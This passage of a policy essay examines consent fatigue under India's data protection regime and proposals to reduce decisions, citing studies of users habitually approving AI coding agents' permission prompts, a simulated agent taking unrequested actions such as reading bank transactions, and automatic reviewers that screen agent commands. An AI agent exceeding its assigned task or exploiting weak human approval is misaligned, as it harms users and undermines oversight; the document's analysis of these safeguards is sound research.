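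iSPIRT's *Privacy in the Age of AI* describes a different sort of body, though. There a collaborative is a "neutral yet entrepreneurial" organisation that signs contracts with the institutions that hold data, prepares their datasets, collects payments from developers and passes them on to the institutions. Most collaboratives will probably be for-profit companies, in iSPIRT's view, and they will compete with each other. They would compete for hospitals and banks, since those are the parties that sign. In iSPIRT's example of drug trials, the patients aren't members of the collaborative.

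A company like that is more like a broker than a union. It earns money when a deal goes through, and a patient who dislikes the deal can't vote on it or resign as a member. She could withdraw her consent from the hospital only if the hospital had relied on consent. The drafters could fix some of this by requiring a collaborative to give patients seats on its board, or to owe them the duty of loyalty that a consent manager owes. Neither would be hard to write into standards, but the payments would still come from developers.

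Members' freedom to leave also weakens a group's bargaining position. Suppose a cooperative represents 300,000 of the million customers whose statements the software company wants, and it refuses to let the company train on them. The company could offer each member 200 rupees to consent on her own. Any one member would lose little by accepting, because the model would be much the same without her data, so the group could lose its members one by one. A trade union can sometimes prevent this with a contract that covers the whole workplace. A data cooperative could hardly forbid its members to consent individually, and doing so would take away the choice that consent is supposed to give them.

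Indian law already allows a modest kind of group action. A cooperative or a traders' association could study a request, publish its advice, and let each member approve, refuse or withdraw through her own consent manager. Because each member would make her own decision, its validity wouldn't depend on anyone's authority to act for her. If the association advised its members to withdraw and 100,000 of them did so in the same week, the company would have to drop a tenth of its data from the next version of the model, which it would notice far more than one shopkeeper's refusal.

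## Whether people can make so many decisions

A traders' association can study a request on its members' behalf, but each member still has to answer it. The shopkeeper also gets requests from her bank, her apps, the websites she visits and the agent that searches for loans. Many critics of consent think the number of requests defeats the whole approach, however good the software that delivers them. Their argument goes like this:

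1. Requests multiply with the number of services people use, the purposes each service has and the actions each agent takes.
2. The attention people can give to requests stays about the same.
3. People therefore start approving by habit.
4. An approval given by habit doesn't express a choice, so it can't justify what a company does with the data.

The best-known argument that people cannot make so many decisions comes from the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove. *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013) describes a system in which the law gives people rights over their data, leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits of each use, and treats almost any use as legitimate once they consent. Solove argues that people are bad at this weighing and that there are too many organisations to deal with one by one. According to Public Citizen's *Dan Solove takes on the privacy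 paradox*, he later wrote that managing one's own privacy "does not scale".

Solove also argues that people have to judge the combined risk of everything they share, which would be hard even with unlimited attention. The shopkeeper might let a budgeting app see her spending, a delivery app see her address and a pharmacy see her prescriptions. Each request looks harmless, but a company that combined the three could work out that she is ill and short of money.

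### The time it takes to read requests

The usual estimate of the reading time dates from 2008 and comes from McDonald and Cranor's *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*. They measured the policies of the 75 most popular websites and found a typical length of 2,514 words, or ten minutes at 250 words a minute. From audience data they estimated that the average American internet user visited 995 different sites a year at home and 467 at work. Reading every site's policy once would take 1,462 × 10 minutes, or 244 hours a year. Their range was 181 to 304 hours. (Their conclusion gives 201 hours, which doesn't match their own calculation.)

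The number of sites is a rough extrapolation from monthly data. The estimated reading time is too high for a consent manager, because a notice under MeitY's Rules covers a specific use and should be much shorter than a privacy policy. At one minute each, 1,462 notices would take about 24 hours a year, a tenth of the original estimate, but people would still have to make four decisions a day.

Rules that make each request clearer, such as India's requirement to ask separately for each purpose, can also increase the number of requests. AI agents add many more. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), some users would have to answer hundreds of prompts in a single session.

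### What people do when requests pile up

Experiments on cookie banners show that the design of a request changes the answer. In 2019 Christine Utz and colleagues published experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors accepted tracking more often when the banner offered a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Utz and colleagues estimated that if websites left every option off by default and asked about each purpose, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party tracking.

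Midas Nouwens and colleagues tested consent banner designs on 40 people in 2020. Removing the reject button from the first screen raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting detailed controls on that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the results suggest that people's choices depended partly on the banner's design and not only on their preferences about tracking.

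The most direct evidence that people approve requests out of habit comes from AI coding agents, which ask before they run commands on a user's computer. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

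Anthropic used the result to promote an automatic reviewer that replaces the prompts. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. But the stakes were equally low throughout a session, so low stakes can't easily explain why people caught fewer commands as the session went on.

People give more flattering accounts of themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

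Some users give up on approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear.

These findings apply best to requests that arrive in quick succession, as banners and agent prompts do. A lender's request for a bank statement comes a few times a year, usually when the customer wants something from the lender, so she is unlikely to approve it without noticing, though she may feel unable to refuse.

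### Whether a habitual yes is a choice

Habit alone doesn't make a decision meaningless, since someone who buys the same bread every week has still chosen it. A better test is whether the person would have answered a different request differently. Most of Anthropic's testers failed it, because they approved a dangerous command just as they had approved the routine ones.

Ignoring requests can also be sensible. According to Public Citizen, Solove considers it rational for people not to manage their privacy, given how much work it would take. But if a shopkeeper clicks "yes" to save time, the company can't infer from her click whether she minds its training a model on her records. Salerno and colleagues similarly advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

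Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. A plan describes a whole piece of work, so it gives the user something to judge. The argument against consent is therefore convincing for long runs of small requests but not for every request.

Even someone who reads a consent request carefully can't foresee everything the trained model will do. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of a voice actor who agrees to the use of recordings for narrating audiobooks. The resulting model could also imitate the actor making political endorsements.

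Solove's more recent paper, *Murky Consent*, proposes that consent of this doubtful kind should give a company only a "very restricted and weak license" to use data, according to the abstract reproduced on the privacy news site PogoWasRight. Other rules would limit exploitative and harmful uses, much as a duty of loyalty would. This would give lawmakers more responsibility, but it would avoid what Solove calls the consent dilemma, in which banning uses outright protects people by taking away their choice.

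### Ways to reduce the number of decisions

Other proposals keep the legal force of consent but are meant to reduce the work of giving it. Each also gives more power to someone other than the data principal.

| Proposal | What it spares the person | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| One dashboard for all consents | Remembering and finding old permissions | The dashboard's operator, which decides how to present requests |
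| Preferences sent by the browser | Answering the same question on every site | Browser makers, at the expense of websites |
| Refusal as the default | Having to refuse | The lawmakers or regulators who set the default |
| Asking only about risky actions | Approving routine actions | Whoever defines "risky", usually the agent's company |
| Software that decides | Most decisions | The software's maker |

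A consent manager is a dashboard. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, supports a central place for online consent for much the same reason as DEPA's designers did. A dashboard doesn't reduce the number of new requests, and it might increase them by making it easier to reach people. It mainly helps later, when the shopkeeper can review a dozen old permissions together and cancel the ones she no longer needs. She can also see which companies know what about her, which partly answers Solove's point about cumulative harm.

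How well people can manage these decisions depends on what the operator shows them. An operator that put new requests at the top and old permissions three screens down would get more approvals and fewer withdrawals. An Indian consent manager's duty of loyalty should prohibit this design, but a browser or phone company that offered a similar screen would have no such duty under India's Act.

### Preferences that the browser sends

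The idea that browsers could answer consent requests for people is more than twenty years old. The Platform for Privacy Preferences let websites publish their policies in a machine-readable form, so that software could check them against a user's wishes. McDonald and Cranor noted that most users had never become familiar with it, even though popular browsers supported it. A later signal, Do Not Track, told websites that the user refused tracking. According to Kyi and colleagues, it failed because few browsers adopted it enthusiastically and nothing forced websites to obey it.

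Its successor, Global Privacy Control, has legal force in California, but Chrome and Safari don't offer it as a built-in setting. California's Opt Me Out Act will require all major browsers to include an opt-out signal by 1 January 2027, according to iubenda's *Browser-level consent signals*. Browser makers, rather than websites, will then decide where the choice appears and how it is described. Google makes Chrome and also sells advertising, so it has a reason to make the setting hard to notice.

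The European Commission's proposed browser signal went further. People could have given or refused consent with one click, and a company could not have asked again for six months (Euronews, 2026). The Commission expected the signal to save businesses €820 million and public bodies €320 million. The member states removed it from their draft on 18 June 2026, after lobbying in which Google played a central role, according to PPC Land. In September, 19 groups asked for the signal's return and wanted signals to bind each company for each purpose (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*).

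Lewiatan (2026), a Polish employers' confederation, argues in a joint position that a browser signal can express a refusal on every site but can hardly express valid consent. Consent under European law must be specific and informed, and a general setting is neither. This objection is reasonable, but it only justifies limiting the signal to refusals. A signal limited in this way would still remove most of the banners for people who don't want tracking.

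### Standing rules for agents

People could also set rules for their agents in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the agent's assigned tasks, and seven, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond them.

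One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI model didn't allow automatically. The third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Group | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
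| AI model screened actions first | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The people who set rules saw fewer prompts but had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They felt no less in control than the other groups.

Some of those approvals may have reflected what people wanted. Everyone with an "ask" rule let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. But 15 of the 23 people the agent asked also let it read their bank transactions, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that decided on every action. Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, which weakens the comparison. The gap with the AI-screened group also wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

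### One person's decisions in a year

Suppose that in 2028 the shopkeeper visits 500 websites that ask about tracking. She has accounts with 30 companies, and each asks separately about marketing, sharing data with partners and AI training. She receives ten requests for financial records. She gives her agent a task on 250 days, and it asks for permission six times per task. A notice takes two minutes to read properly. An agent's prompt takes 15 seconds, about twice as long as Yan's participants spent.

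Now suppose she spends two minutes setting each of ten standing preferences. Her browser refuses tracking everywhere except on 20 sites where she wants to decide for herself. She refuses marketing and sharing in advance but still wants to see requests for AI training. Her rules for the agent cut its prompts by 39%, as in Yan's experiment.

| Decisions in a year | Without standing preferences | With standing preferences |
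|---|---|---|
| Website tracking | 500 | 20 |
| Marketing, sharing and AI training | 90 | 30 |
| Financial records | 10 | 10 |
| Agent prompts | 1,500 | 908 |
| Setting the preferences | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **2,100** | **978** |
| **Time needed** | **26 hours** | **6 hours** |

Twenty-six hours a year is only half an hour a week, so time alone doesn't make consent impossible. The bigger problem is that she would have to stay alert through almost six interruptions a day, most of them harmless.

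Standing preferences cut the time by about three-quarters, but 93% of the remaining decisions are agent prompts, which people are especially likely to approve by habit. Firmer rules that let only one agent prompt in ten reach her would cut her total to 220 decisions, but Yan's participants mostly avoided such rules. The example also assumes that every website and company respects her preferences, but no rule in India requires websites to obey a browser's signal.

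### Refusal as the default

India's Act already treats silence as refusal, so a person who ignores a request doesn't share her data. This protects people who don't pay attention, but it could leave gaps in the data like those in the Canadian stroke registry.

A company can also weaken the default by asking repeatedly. Suppose there is a 10% chance each time that the shopkeeper taps "yes" by mistake or to make the request go away. If the company asks every month, the chance that she agrees at least once in a year is 72% (1 − 0.9^12). If it may ask only every six months, the chance is 19% (1 − 0.9^2). A limit on repeated requests, like the one the Commission proposed, would therefore matter about as much as the default. A consent manager could easily enforce such a limit on requests it carries, but not on those companies send directly.

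### Asking only about risky actions

Software could approve routine actions and save the user's attention for dangerous ones. People already try to focus on dangerous requests themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In Yan's experiment, the AI model filtered out eight harmless actions and showed participants all seven unrequested ones. Participants still approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Eighteen actions may be too few for fatigue to set in, so filtering could help more over a working day.

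Software also makes mistakes about what is risky. Yan built a classifier that sorted agents' tools by their descriptions, then simulated a rule that blocked one category at a time. The rule let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that only risk-based screening had the potential for both few interruptions and high security, and that no product in its sample used it.

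The definition of risk matters even more for personal data. Anthropic's reviewer mainly looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, although it also has rules about confidential information. A request to train a loan model on the shopkeeper's statement would probably count as low-risk, because it does her almost no harm. She might never see that request, even though it is the one she would most like to refuse.

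### Software that decides

Anthropic's automatic reviewer removes most prompts, and it became the default for many users of the company's coding agent in August 2026. In the test where people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, the reviewer blocked 89%. If 15 of the shopkeeper's 1,500 agent prompts were dangerous and the same rates applied, she would stop about two and the reviewer would stop about 13. In October, Anthropic said it would also make the reviewer the default in most of its other apps.

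This is good evidence for letting software block dangerous actions. It is weaker evidence for letting it give consent, because the reviewer judges whether an action is harmful or unwanted by the user, and two careful people can disagree about whether to share the same harmless record.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to predict individual preferences. They asked roughly 200 people whether an imaginary assistant could share various kinds of data, then trained software on each person's answers and those of similar people. It predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly, but approving every request in the test data would have matched people's answers 69% of the time. The test also included only answers of "always" or "never", which are probably the easiest to predict.

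The software wrongly approved about 15% of the requests that people had refused. When Wu and colleagues let it decide only when its confidence was very high, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided only 25.9% of requests. At those rates, it would decide about 155 of the shopkeeper's 600 notices, get about nine of them wrong, and leave about 445 for her.

Software that learns from people's past answers also learns their mistakes. Participants often shared data that a task didn't need. When they wrongly believed such data was necessary, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. A program trained on those answers would keep oversharing without asking again.

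The maker of the software would gain a great deal of power, since a small change to the software's settings could approve thousands of extra requests. If the maker also wanted the data, or took payment from companies that did, users would have trouble noticing that the software was biased towards approving requests. Jenkins and colleagues argue that real oversight requires the knowledge to understand a situation and the power and authority to intervene. The shopkeeper would need at least a readable list of what the software had approved and a way to reverse those approvals, and she would still have to find time to check the list.
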